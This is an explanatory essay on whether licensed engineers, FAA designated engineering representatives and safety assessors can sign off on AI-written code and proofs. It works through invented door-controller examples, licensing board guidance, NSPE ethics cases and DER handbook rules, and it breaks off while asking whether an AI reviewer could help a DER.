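# Human sign-off on code and proofs written by AI

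## What a professional signature asserts, and who gives one

A professional sign-off is a recorded statement, by a named person, that others may use a piece of work. If the statement is wrong, that person has to answer for it. Industries in which a design error can kill people rely heavily on sign-offs. In the United States, a licensed engineer seals the drawings of a bridge before a contractor builds it. In aviation, a private engineer with delegated government authority signs a form to approve the technical data behind a new aircraft part. Railways often bring in an outside assessor before they use new signalling for passenger trains.

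These arrangements developed for work done by people. An AI model may now write the program that a signer has to judge, and perhaps also the mathematical proof that the program is correct. The signer then answers for something that no person wrote and that possibly no person has read in full. People already sign for work they only partly understand. The chief engineer of any large project, for example, relies on specialists who know their own parts better. When an AI writes the work, there may be no such specialists, which raises the question of whether a person can be accountable for work that nobody involved understands.

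### Three signers

US states license engineers, and a licensed engineer takes professional responsibility for a document by signing it and stamping it with an official seal. Licensing law requires the engineer to have been in responsible charge of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) quotes the definition of responsible charge in the model law of NCEES, the council of US licensing boards, as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. In NSPE's view, the engineer must take part from conception to completion, and someone who only reviews drawings after others have prepared them does not qualify. On this reading, an engineer who seals a document vouches for how the work was done as well as for the result, though each state writes its own law.

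Aviation divides the work differently. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) appoints private engineers as designated engineering representatives, or DERs, to examine technical data on its behalf. According to the FAA's *Designated Engineering Representatives (DER)*, some work for an aircraft company and may approve only that company's data, while others are consultants who may work for any client. Under the FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* (2017), the applicant, the company seeking approval, must show that its design meets the airworthiness requirements. The DER then decides whether the data show this and, if they do, records a finding of compliance on FAA Form 8110-3. With this finding the DER approves the data, but an individual DER cannot issue the certificate for an aircraft type.

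The third signer is the independent safety assessor (ISA), a person or body outside the development team who judges whether the developers have adequately shown that a system is safe. This role varies more than the other two. The developer, the operator or a safety authority may choose the assessor, depending on the industry and the contract. The signed report usually gives an opinion, sometimes with conditions, that someone else relies on to let the system into service.

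| | Licensed engineer (US) | DER | ISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the signer | A state board grants the licence; an employer or client gives the engineer the job | The FAA | Usually the developer, the operator or a safety authority |
| What the signer asserts | "I take professional responsibility for this engineering work" | "These data show compliance with the stated requirements" | "In my judgement the developers have (or have not) adequately shown that this system is safe" |
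| Must the signer have directed the work? | Yes | No | No, and an assessor who had directed it would not be independent |
| Who can punish a bad signature | The state board, through the licence; courts | The FAA, by ending the appointment; courts | Clients and authorities, by refusing the assessor's work; a professional or accrediting body, where there is one; courts |

The assertions in the table are paraphrases, not the official wording of any seal or form.

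The row about directing the work matters most when AI is the author. A licensed engineer vouches for work that she directed, while a DER or an ISA judges work that other people did. A small exception is that the FAA lets flight test pilot DERs both prepare and approve flight test information. A company DER may have the same employer as the people who produced the data, so the FAA insists that the company give its DER enough independence to be objective.

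When AI replaces the human author, the signers lose different things. The engineer may lose the right to sign, because engineers must direct the work they seal and it is far from clear that prompting a model counts as direction. The DER and the assessor never needed to direct the work, so AI authorship does not by itself disqualify them, but they do lose evidence. They can no longer ask the designer the reason for a 200-millisecond timeout, or notice the designer hesitate when asked about an untested case. The applicant still has to show compliance, but its staff may know the program little better than the DER does.

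### Authorship, approval, accountability and liability

People use these four words interchangeably in everyday speech, which often does no harm with human authors because the same few people write, approve and answer for a design. An invented example shows how the words differ.

A language model writes the code that holds a lift level with the floor while passengers step in, so the model is the author. A team leader at the lift company looks over the change and adds it to the product. This is approval, a decision to let the work go forward. The company's chief engineer signs the safety statement and so takes on accountability, the duty to answer for the decision and to bear consequences if it was wrong. Later, a lift drops and a passenger breaks a leg. Everyone at the company took reasonable care, but a court still orders the company to compensate the passenger. This duty to pay is liability,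 which product law in many places can impose even when nobody was careless.

The chief engineer might lose her licence without owing the passenger anything, and the company might owe a great deal even if nobody in it deserves a reprimand. DERs can be held both accountable and liable. The federal rules in the eCFR's *Certification of Representatives* let the FAA end a DER's appointment if the DER has not properly performed the duties, or for any reason the Administrator considers appropriate. A DER represents the FAA but remains a private individual under general tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, and the FAA says it "cannot shelter or protect DERs from the consequences of their findings".

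An AI model can fill the first of the four positions, and a company could set one up to fill the second by approving changes automatically. It can't fill the other two, because it has no licence to lose and no money to pay with. It also can't be questioned later about its work. Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that the usual controls on software changes rely on the author staying around, so that a colleague can ask later what the author did and why. Once an AI agent's session ends, there is nobody to ask. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, a company that sells software-delivery tools, and they propose a new kind of log to fill this gap. They therefore have an interest in making the gap look large, but their observation holds regardless of the product.

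They also distinguish professional signatures from digital ones. A valid digital signature on a file shows who signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the claims in the file are true. A professional signature is supposed to mean that a person has judged the claims and will suffer if the judgement was careless. The FAA explicitly requires understanding from DERs, who must not sign until all the supporting data is "available, understood" and listed on the form.

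### How much code AI writes

In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The figure had been 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024. Kainan and Hershman, citing Pichai's own statement, add that engineers approve the AI-generated code, which matters more for sign-off than the percentage does. In the terms of the lift example, Google's engineers have moved from authorship to approval.

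Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a similar number and explained more clearly what it measures. In *When AI builds itself*, the company reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The count covers lines that went into production and that the company can trace to Claude. Company leaders have publicly given a higher estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

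The best available count from outside the AI companies covers pull requests, which are proposals to change a project, on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 40% of them began with an AI agent's draft in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Pull requests can contain anywhere from a few lines to thousands, so these figures don't measure the share of code written by AI.

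None of these numbers comes from safety-critical software. Google and Anthropic build AI, so they have reasons to use it early and to publicize that use, and most of the code on GitHub could fail without hurting anyone. The share in flight computers or railway signalling may well be much lower. But an industry that adopts the same tools should expect work to pile up for the person who has to check and sign it. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review became a bottleneck. Individual changes may also be harder to review, since Rojas reports that about 87% of agent-started pull requests touch several files, compared with 79% of the rest.

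### A train door, and what a proof covers

Consider a metro operator that is buying a new door controller, the small computer that decides whether a train's doors may open. The controller must keep the doors closed while the train moves. The case is invented, and so are its numbers:

- People wrote a specification of 300 lines.
- An AI model wrote 20,000 lines of code.
- An AI model also wrote 150,000 lines of proof that the code meets the specification.

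A *specification* is the statement of what a program must do, against which someone can check it. For the door controller, one line might require the door-release signal to be off whenever the measured speed is above zero, without describing how to achieve this. The *code* is the set of instructions that the controller carries out many times a second as it reads the speed sensor, the driver's buttons and the lock on each door. It runs to 20,000 lines largely because it must also handle start-up, broken sensors and contradictory readings.

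Engineers usually check code against a specification by testing it. For example, an engineer feeds in a speed of 40 km/h, presses the button, and sees whether the release stays off. Each test covers one situation, and nobody can test them all. A proof covers every situation that the specification describes. Suppose the code switches the release on only if the driver has pressed the button *and* the measured speed is exactly zero. At any measured speed above zero, the second condition is false, so the release is off. This argument doesn't depend on a particular speed, so it holds for all speeds above zero.

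For a program of realistic size, such an argument has so many steps that a human reader would start skimming. A *machine-checked proof* avoids this problem. Its author writes it in a formal language whose rules are exact enough for another program, the *proof checker*, to verify every step. The checker rejects a false step whether an AI model or a professor wrote it, and this is the main reason to hope that a signer could rely on 150,000 lines she has not read.

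The hope has a limit, which engineers call the *trusted base*: everything that the result depends on but does not itself prove. The checker belongs to it, since a faulty checker might accept a faulty proof. So do the axioms, the statements that the proof takes for granted, and the assumptions about hardware. In the door controller one of those assumptions does a lot of work. Write *v* for the train's true speed and *m* for the speed that the sensor measures. The proof establishes this:

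If *m* > 0, the release is off.

Passengers need something else:

If *v* > 0, the release is off.

To get from the first statement to the second, somebody has to assume that *m* > 0 whenever *v* > 0. That assumption can fail on an icy rail, where a braked wheel can lock and slide, and a sensor that counts wheel turns then measures zero while the train is still moving. If the driver presses the button at that moment, the doors can open even though every line of the proof is correct.

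The proof also doesn't cover the choice of specification. The checker can confirm that the code meets the 300-line specification, but people who know trains have to judge whether that specification is the right one.

The sizes determine how much a signer can check personally. At one line a minute, an optimistic pace for difficult material, she could read the specification in five hours. The code would take her about 333 hours, or eight working weeks, and the proof 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time reading. An engineer asked to seal the controller would need that much time to read everything, and so would an ISA. A DER doesn't work on trains, but would need the same time for an aircraft door controller of the same size.

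The signer can read the specification in a day, but she won't be given enough time to read the program and the proof. A checker has confirmed that every step of the proof holds. What must she understand for herself before she can honestly sign the statement that the doors will stay closed?

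## Deciding whether a licensed engineer may seal AI-generated work

In the United States, the engineer in the door example would probably never have to seal the controller's software. Most states exempt engineers from licensing when they work on their employer's own manufactured products, a rule known as the industry exemption. A company that builds train doors can therefore sell a controller with code written by unlicensed staff. A seal is usually needed only if a firm offers engineering services to the public, an authority has to approve the plans, or the customer's contract requires one.

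The country no longer has a licensing exam in software engineering either. NCEES, which writes the exams for the state boards, introduced one in 2013 and later announced that April 2019 would be the last sitting. At the time of the announcement, 81 candidates had taken the exam over five sittings, and only 19 people had registered for April 2018. NSPE (2018) counted 15 first-time candidates in April 2017, against 317 in chemical engineering. Tim Miller, then NCEES's director of exam services, told the society's magazine that it was hard to attract candidates if the boards didn't regulate the profession. Software engineers can still qualify through the computer engineering exam, which IEEE-USA InSight recommended to those with the right background. That exam covers embedded software, which runs inside devices such as door controllers.

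British Columbia has licensed software engineers since 1999. In *Software Engineering Applicants*, the province's regulator, Engineers and Geoscientists BC, counts more than 700 engineers and trainees in the field. It treats software as engineering if its development needed a systematic, disciplined and quantifiable approach, and if people could reasonably expect a failure to harm life, health, property or the environment, among other things. The door controller meets both conditions. Under the regulator's *Software Engineering Registration Flowchart*, an unregistered programmer may do such work only if a registered software engineer directly supervises all of it and takes full responsibility. Rankin (2021), a practice adviser at the regulator, explains that registrants must also seal any engineering document that is complete for its purpose and that others will rely on. A safety report on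 the controller would therefore need a seal in Vancouver, though quite possibly not in Chicago.

NSPE argues that people who design or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the standards of professional licensure. For now the sealing rules bind few American programmers, but they are still the most detailed legal rules on when one person may vouch for work that someone else produced. Licensing boards have begun to apply them to AI.

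### What responsible charge requires

Some states spell out what an engineer must do to have responsible charge of the work she seals. North Carolina's transport department summarises that state's rule in training slides (NCDOT, 2026). The engineer must have full professional knowledge of the work, have the authority to change or reject it both while it is in progress and at the end, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions.

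Until the North Carolina board widened its rule in May 2024, an engineer there could exercise responsible charge only over employees, according to Eben's *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed*. An AI model is not an employee, so under the old wording an engineer might have been unable to take responsible charge of its work.

NSPE doesn't accept a mere review of finished documents as responsible charge, but it does let an engineer delegate engineering decisions to people over whom she has "supervisory direction and control authority." It is an open question whether she may also delegate them to a machine.

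### A checked report and a skimmed design

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on how the society's code of ethics applies to particular situations. The society can't take away anyone's licence, but its board seems to have worked through an AI case in more detail than any licensing board has. Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns an environmental engineer whose mentor used to check the engineer's drafts and had just retired. A client wanted a report on a groundwater contaminant, including an analysis of data from a site the engineer had observed for over a year. The client also wanted plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure there. The engineer used AI for both jobs and didn't tell the client.

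For the report, the engineer gave the client's information to a language model and refined the draft with a few prompts. The engineer then checked the draft thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and running the phrasing through a search engine to make sure it didn't copy anyone's text. For the design, the engineer used an AI drafting tool that was new to the market, gave the result a cursory review and adjusted some elements to fit the site. The client found that some dimensions didn't line up and that safety features required by local regulations were missing.

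The ethics board decided that the report had remained under the engineer's direction and control, but that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge of the design. The same competent person had done both, so the difference was how well the engineer had checked each one. The board inferred the poor checking partly from the errors that the client found. An engineer who skimmed a design that happened to be correct would presumably have broken the same rule, but the board would have had much less evidence of it.

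The board approved even the report only in part. The engineer had put the client's private information into an open AI interface without permission, which the board considered equivalent to making it public, and hadn't cited the necessary technical sources.

The ruling on the report doesn't fit easily with NSPE's own definition of responsible charge. A model wrote the first draft, and the board accepted the result because of the review, cross-checking and adjustments that followed. The ruling and the definition are compatible only if gathering the data, prompting the model and knowing the site beforehand count as involvement. The board doesn't say this explicitly. If that is what it meant, the ruling would also favor an engineer who writes a specification and lets a model write the code.

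The board traces its reasoning to two older cases. In Case 90-6, about 35 years ago, it allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-assisted drafting and design, whether they had prepared the documents themselves or directed other engineers who did. Even then, it named AI as the next step and worried that engineers would use such tools as a "crutch or substitute for judgement". In Case 98-3, an engineer received a mailed advertisement for a CD-ROM that would supposedly let people with no design experience design and cost any construction project, even a highway, by pointing and clicking. The engineer ordered it and began to offer design and construction services without experience in the field. The board called this unethical. A door engineer could fail in either way, by not knowing train doors or by knowing them well but not checking this controller closely.

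The board compares using AI to giving a problem to an engineering intern. The engineer sets guidelines and constraints, questions the results, and accepts them only once she understands them and is satisfied that they meet professional standards. This explains why AI authorship doesn't rule out a seal, since engineers have always sealed juniors' calculations. But an engineer who has worked with an intern for a year knows which mistakes he tends to make, whereas a software update may replace a model overnight with one that makes different mistakes. AI may also produce 170,000 lines of code and proof at once, far more than an intern could give the engineer to check.

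The opinion is inconsistent on disclosure. The board writes in its discussion that AI "fundamentally shaped" both documents and that engineers' duty to give credit therefore calls for disclosure. But it concludes that engineers have no obligation to tell the client unless the contract requires it, and only suggests that they consider doing so when AI plays a significant role. The conclusion is the ruling, so the engineer didn't breach the code by not disclosing the use of AI.

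### How much of the output she must understand

Licensing authorities differ widely on whether an engineer may seal AI-generated work. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors demands the least. In its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024), the board treated AI as one more software tool and decided that its existing rules were adequate. Under the opinion, licensees should review the output to make sure it is complete, accurate and consistent with accepted engineering principles, and shouldn't use AI for work in which they aren't already competent.

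NCEES members adopted a more specific position statement on AI, numbered 6.10, at their annual meeting (NCEES, 2025). Under the statement, licensed professionals must check AI output independently before using it, and the results should be verifiable, with a record of the methods, data sources and assumptions. Professionals must understand what AI can and can't do, but the statement doesn't require them to understand each output. NCEES leaves the actual rules to the state boards. In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the text to its licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). In the covering letter, the board mentioned a noticeable national increase in AI-generated plans and technical analyses, and added that Idaho had not adopted the statement into law or rule.

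The Canadian advice is stricter. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), Engineers and Geoscientists BC tells engineers not to rely on AI output in projects with safety or environmental risks unless they understand "the underlying processes and reasoning" behind it. Ontario's regulator has adopted the document as a guideline. Taken literally, this advice would exclude today's language models from safety work, because nobody can fully trace how a model arrives at a particular line of code. On a looser reading, the engineer only has to understand why the output is right. BC's checklist supports the looser reading, since one of its questions is whether the engineers could have produced the same result by conventional methods. If a risk assessment shows that the work is high-risk, a separate engineer must also review it independently.

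The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors turned that checklist question into a requirement. Under its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a licensee who uses AI must "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program", but doesn't actually have to reproduce it.

This requirement is easy to meet in much traditional engineering. Suppose an AI tool calculates the largest bending moment in a simply supported beam 6 metres long that carries an even load of 10 kilonewtons per metre. The textbook formula is *M* = *wL*²/8, where *w* is the load per metre and *L* is the length, so the engineer can get 10 × 36 / 8 = 45 kilonewton-metres in a minute. If the tool gave 54, she knows something is wrong.

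The door controller is a harder case. In a year or two, a good engineer could write a controller that did the same job, but not the same 20,000 lines, so "reproducing" must mean reaching an equivalent result. Few licensed engineers, however, have the specialist skill to write 150,000 lines of formal proof in any amount of time. One solution is to treat the controller as the output and the proof as a check on it. The engineer would then need to be able to build the controller and run the proof checker, which isn't an AI program. The board might accept this argument, but it doesn't seem to have ruled on anything like it.

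| | What she must do with AI output | Legal force | Could she seal the controller without reading the proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors | Review it for completeness and accuracy | The board's reading of rules that bind licensees | Probably |
| NCEES, statement 6.10 | Check it independently | None until a state adopts it | Probably, since running a proof checker is an independent check |
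| NSPE, Case 24-2 | Challenge it and understand it | None over licences | Unclear |
| Engineers and Geoscientists BC | Understand the reasoning behind it | Advice on meeting binding bylaws | Only on the looser reading |
| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | Be able to reproduce it without AI | Guidelines on applying a binding rule | Only if the proof counts as a check |

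### Does steering an agent count as direction?

Suppose the door engineer writes the 300-line specification herself, divides the work into parts, and spends six weeks directing a coding agent, an AI system that carries out long programming tasks on its own. It is unclear whether she had responsible charge of the work.

The engineer has a decent case for sealing the work. The central engineering decision is when the doors may open, and she made it when she wrote the specification. NSPE's definition lets her leave other decisions to those she directs, and its ethics board accepted a report that a model drafted from an engineer's data and prompts.

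The 20,000 lines of code contain many decisions that the 300 lines of specification don't settle. For example, the agent has to choose how the code handles a speed sensor that stops sending readings. Suppose it has the code keep using the last reading for five seconds before raising an alarm. If the sensor fails just before the train pulls away from a platform, that last reading is zero. A metro train that accelerates at 1 metre per second per second reaches 18 km/h in those five seconds, while the measured speed in the controller's memory stays at zero. The doors can then open if the driver presses the button. The proof still holds, because the specification requires only that the release be off when the *measured* speed is above zero.

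The engineer can't have directed that decision if she never knew it was needed. North Carolina's rule requires direction throughout the development of the work, and an agent can do a lot of development overnight while nobody is watching. The "others" in NSPE's definition are also surely people, who can be expected to ask when a requirement is unclear.

The most sensible position is that an engineer who writes a specification counts as involved in the decisions it settles. If she steers the agent, she also counts as involved in the decisions she saw while she could still change them. Anything else in the code is, at best, work she reviewed afterwards, and she has to find it before she can adopt it as her own. She could tell the agent to list every behaviour the specification leaves open and then decide each one herself, but the agent may omit some, so someone else should search the code as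 well.

### What the boards have done in 2026

Regulators are still mostly asking questions. In *Regulation in the AI Era* (2025), Zana Raybon, who runs Florida's board, asked whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" what an algorithm produces. Monica Gilmore, the executive director of Mississippi's board, wrote in the April 2026 issue of NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* that engineers will answer for anything they seal, and asked whether that is enough when AI did the design or the calculations. Alberta's regulator, APEGA, republished its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) in March, reminding licensees that their existing obligations still apply when they use AI.

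The most practical proposal comes from Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, in the June 2026 issue of NCEES's *Licensure Exchange*. She thinks an investigator handling a complaint should ask, beyond whether the engineer used AI, whether it was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and under professional oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the output. Cornett expects guidance to be inconsistent for some time and would have firms start by using AI for scheduling and summaries before using it on anything that an engineer seals. Her slogan, "supervise your intern, monitor your AI", treats the two as different.

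New model rules on AI don't seem close. NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) listed 96 motions for the August annual meeting. None of their titles mention AI, although many give little more than the number of the rule to amend.

No US board appears to have disciplined an engineer over AI-generated work. When one does, it will probably bring the familiar charge of sealing work in which the engineer had no real part. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors (2025) disciplined a Houston engineer that November partly because he hadn't limited his seal to his own work, work he directly supervised, and standard specifications he had reviewed. In the US Virgin Islands, an engineer testified that his only role in a set of land surveys was to let someone else use his seal, according to VI Consortium's *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use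 of Professional Seal*. Neither case involved AI, but an engineer who seals a program that an AI agent finished without her would have little defence against the same charge.

Licensing boards mostly act on complaints, so a careless seal on AI-written code could easily go unnoticed until something broke. In the year to June 2025, Raybon's office renewed 41,603 licences, processed 192 complaints about engineers, issued 17 final orders, suspended two licences and revoked none.

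### Sealing what someone else designed

Long before AI, engineers sometimes sealed designs by people they had never supervised. If an engineer dies, retires or falls out with the client, a successor may have to take over the drawings. The Florida Administrative Code's *Procedures for a Successor Professional Engineer Adopting As His Own the Work* used to require the successor to be able to prove that he had "in fact recreated all the work" of the original engineer, with his own calculations, site visits and research, though he didn't have to redraw the plans. The current version, *Procedures for a Successor Professional Engineer Adopting As Their Own the Work* (2019), no longer contains that phrase and refers to a state statute for the standard. Successors must still document their calculations and research and produce them on demand.

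Typing out the door controller's code is like drawing the plans. A successor engineer following the spirit of the old Florida rule would not need to rewrite the 20,000 lines, but she would work out for herself what the controller should do when each sensor fails and then compare her answers with the code. She would very likely notice the five seconds. North Carolina now expects engineers who use AI to do something close to this independent check.

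Successor rules, however, assume that a licensed professional made the first version. The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects* (2008) shows how much this can matter. An architect refused to seal his plans for a warehouse and office until the builder paid him another $17,000. The builder hired Bruce Bird, an engineer, instead. Bird reviewed the plans, did structural and storm-water calculations, revised the roof structure, moved a doorway and sealed every page. The state board suspended his licence for three years because he had never supervised the architect.

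All seven judges sided with Bird. The statute covers documents "prepared" by the licensee, and they held that a licensee can prepare a document without drafting it from scratch. Bird had prepared the plans because he had reviewed them thoroughly, corrected them and accepted responsibility for the whole project. An engineer with AI-written code could use the same argument, except that the court allowed review to replace supervision because the architect was also licensed. The court said that an engineer who seals the work of an unlicensed person must have supervised that work directly, and a model has no licence. Missouri repealed the regulation behind that remark in 2004, but the statute that the court was interpreting also contained the phrase "immediate personal supervision".

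Utah's sealing statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, is more permissive. It lets an engineer seal plans prepared by "a person exempt from licensure" if she reviews them thoroughly and makes any necessary corrections. An AI model almost certainly doesn't count as a person, but if an exempt employee used AI to prepare a plan, a licensed engineer could argue that the employee prepared it and that the engineer's review was enough. This argument seems untested, and the statute was plainly written with buildings in mind.

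The right to seal work also creates a duty to check it, as the engineers of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City learned. In 1981, suspended walkways there collapsed, killing 114 people and injuring about 186. In the original design, an upper and a lower walkway hung from the same long steel rods. In what looked like a change for convenience, the steel fabricator's drawings replaced these with two sets of shorter rods, so that the lower walkway hung from the beams of the upper one. If each walkway puts a load *P* on a connection, the change doubled the load on the upper connection from *P* to 2*P*.

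In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects* (1988), a state appeals court upheld the discipline of engineers who, according to a later summary by the Supreme Court of Missouri, had sealed documents without reviewing drawings that the fabricator's employees had prepared. Their offence was failing to check, not failing to supervise. A coding agent can easily make a change that needs the same kind of check, for example by restructuring a function to simplify the proof. An engineer who sealed the program without noticing the change would risk her licence, in addition to any damages.

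### A test for the train door

Assume that the operator's contract requires a licensed engineer's seal on the door controller. She can then put five questions to herself, and a single "no" means that she shouldn't seal:

1. Could she do competent work on train door controls without AI?
2. Did she make the decisions on which passengers' safety depends, or approve them while she could still change them?
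3. Can she explain those decisions, as they stand in the finished code, without asking the model?
4. Has she checked the result by some means that doesn't rely on the model that produced it?
5. Can she meet any further demand from her own board, such as being able to reproduce the output?

An engineer who first sees the controller after it is finished fails the second question, however good the proof is. She could treat the code as a draft, redo the safety decisions as a successor engineer would, and order changes where her decisions differ. Utah's board might accept that if an exempt employee had prepared the work, but under NSPE's definition of responsible charge, her involvement would come too late.

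The engineer who wrote the specification and steered the agent for six weeks does better. She knows train doors, she made the main decisions, and a proof checker and a test rig have confirmed the result. She still fails on the third question if she doesn't know what the code does when the speed sensor stops sending readings. Suppose she searches the code for such cases and finds the five-second rule. She adds a line to the specification that the release must be off whenever there is no fresh speed reading, and has the agent redo the code and the proof. Once she has settled the other open cases the same way and checked the new version, she can probably seal the controller in Texas, but in North Carolina she should write to the board first.

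## Making an aviation compliance finding on AI-generated software

A designated engineering representative (DER) doesn't need to have directed the work she approves, so she can consider a design that a licensed engineer might have to refuse. Suppose an aircraft company submits a controller that keeps a cabin door locked while the cabin is pressurized. It is as big as the train door controller. People wrote 300 lines of specification, and an AI model wrote 20,000 lines of code and 150,000 lines of machine-checked proof.

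The rules for DERs are in their handbook, FAA Order 8110.37. Revision F, from August 2017, still seems to be in force, since the FAA lists it as active. The agency has drafted a revision G, but the draft is undated and the FAA doesn't appear to have issued it. The draft is much blunter than revision F about how much of the data a DER has to review.

### From appointment to signature

The FAA appoints DERs in nine technical fields, such as structures and acoustics, but software isn't one of them. A DER can approve software as part of a field such as systems and equipment if her letter of authorisation allows it. The FAA must also agree to her role in each certification project, usually by accepting a plan that lists the findings it delegates to her. A DER who is new to working with the agency may at first be allowed only to recommend approval, for up to two years, but she must still examine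 the data as thoroughly as if she were approving them.

According to AvBrief's *FAA Wants To Phase Out DERs*, the FAA wants to replace individual DERs with companies that hold the delegated authority themselves. Some readers found no such change in the draft order that AvBrief cited, and in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2024) the FAA had answered "No" when asked whether this was its long-term goal. The FAA doesn't seem to have finalised the draft, and its *Engineering Designee Training Program Information (DER & ODA UM)* still offers initial DER training in 2026, although the agency reports that the number of individual designees is falling.

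For airborne software, applicants normally follow DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011. The FAA accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to get approval. The standard largely covers how a company makes its software. Engineers write requirements, turn them into a design and then into code, test the result, and keep records that connect each step to the one before. How strict this process must be depends on the software's level, which ranges from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would have no effect on safety.

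The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) explain how its engineers and designees review all this. A program's approved design includes at least its requirements, design description, source code and executable code, an index of the exact versions, and a closing report called the accomplishment summary. A reviewer typically picks a requirement and traces it through to the test results. For the cabin door, she might start with the rule that the lock must hold above a certain pressure difference, then find the software requirement that came from it, the part of the design and lines of code that implement it, and the test and its result. She can also check how much of the code the tests exercised, read the quality records and interview the people on the project.

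She may sign several forms during the process, including an early one to approve the company's plans and another to approve a fixed version of the software, called the baseline, so that official FAA tests can begin. The process ends with the approval of the accomplishment summary.

### What the signature on Form 8110-3 covers

A DER can approve technical data only on Form 8110-3. She lists each document with its revision and date, states the purpose of the data, and names the exact regulations the data satisfy. She signs below a statement that the data "have been examined in accordance with established procedures and found to comply".

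The handbook contains a sample form for software. It lists two documents, the plan for the software aspects of certification and the plan for controlling versions. It cites sections 1301 and 1309, which roughly require that equipment do its intended job and that its failures not create an unacceptable hazard. The finding covers "software aspects only". The sample describes the documents as evidence of a development process under DO-178B, a 1992 standard that DO-178C had replaced almost six years before the FAA issued the handbook. In draft revision G, the FAA dropped the sample forms and moved the form itself online.

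The DER's signature is a statement about particular documents and particular regulations, not a guarantee that the code has no errors. Much of the evidence behind it concerns how the company worked, and relying on that evidence is a weakness when AI does the work. Engineers used to spend weeks making a table that links every requirement to its code and tests, and somebody had to think about each requirement to fill it in. A model can fill in the same table in minutes, after it has written the code. The table may well be accurate, but it's no longer evidence that a person thought about each requirement.

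The DER can limit what she signs for. She can note on the form that it covers only some aspects of the data, and two DERs can sign the same form if it shows which of them approved which document. The DER for the cabin door could therefore approve the plans and test results and leave the proof to a colleague who knows formal methods. She can also decline to approve a particular part and send it to the FAA with her reasons.

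She should use these options before she signs, because the FAA has no official procedure for withdrawing a form. If she finds a mistake after the FAA has certified the aircraft, she must tell the office that manages the certificate, which then has to inform the company.

### Whether "understood" means every line

The FAA requires a DER to have "understood" all substantiating data before she signs, but it doesn't define the word. It distinguishes descriptive data, which set out the design, from substantiating data, which support it. Source code is descriptive because it is part of the design, and the proof is substantiating because it is meant to show that the code is right. For the cabin door, a literal reading would oddly require the DER to understand the 150,000 lines of proof but not the 20,000 lines of code that will run on the aircraft.

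The FAA can hardly have intended that. The code still gets reviewed, since the agency strongly cautions DERs to review both kinds of data thoroughly before submitting the form. For the proof, the company could write a short report on what the proof checker established and what it had to assume, and the DER could treat that report as the substantiating data. The FAA might not accept this, because the report would be only as reliable as the proof check it summarised.

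"Understood" probably doesn't mean understanding every line. The FAA calls sampling the "primary means" of assessing whether software complies, and a reviewer who samples reads only part of the code. The agency also concedes in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that modern aircraft are "far too complex for a single human to read and recall" in full. It credits their safety to teams with different kinds of expertise.

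Draft revision G suggests the opposite. In it the FAA says that a DER "must completely review all pertinent data". The agency's own engineers may do only a cursory review if they have confidence in the applicant, but a DER may not take that confidence into account. If every line of code and proof is pertinent, reading those for the cabin door at a line a minute would take more than 2,800 hours. To avoid reading the whole proof, the DER would have to argue that its individual steps are no longer pertinent once a checker has accepted it. That seems a fair argument, but the DER would still have to read all the code.

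A random sample of the code is likely to include a widespread fault but miss an isolated one. Suppose the 20,000 lines consist of 200 functions of 100 lines each, and she reads 20 functions chosen at random, which takes about a working week. If the company regularly broke one of its own coding rules, and 30 functions contain the fault, there is only about a 3% chance that her sample will include none of them. But if a single function mishandles a dead pressure sensor, there is a 90% chance that her sample will not include it.

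Sampling is good at catching bad habits but usually misses isolated mistakes. This was acceptable with human authors because the author had at least thought about each of the other 180 functions, and a colleague had usually reviewed them. The DER used the sample to check that these people had done their jobs. If a model wrote the functions and the company's engineers only skimmed them, the sample could look just as good even though nobody had understood the rest. A DER can partly make up for this by picking, say, ten functions and asking the responsible engineers to explain them without consulting the model.

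So "understood" probably means that the DER can say what each piece of evidence establishes, what it depends on, and why together they satisfy the regulations named on the form. For the cabin door, she would have to notice that the proof concerns the *measured* pressure difference, and look for separate evidence that the sensors measure it correctly. She wouldn't have to follow each step of the proof.

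However, she may not be free to adopt this reading on her own. A DER has no authority to interpret regulations and must consult the FAA before interpreting unclear policy or guidance. It is unclear whether "understood" allows her to rely on a proof checker, so she should get the FAA's answer in writing before the company builds its schedule around it.

### Whether an AI reviewer counts as an "other engineer"

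The FAA lets a DER use "as many experienced engineers as needed" to evaluate the data completely, but she accepts responsibility for the approval when she signs. Could she use a second AI model to read the 20,000 lines for her?

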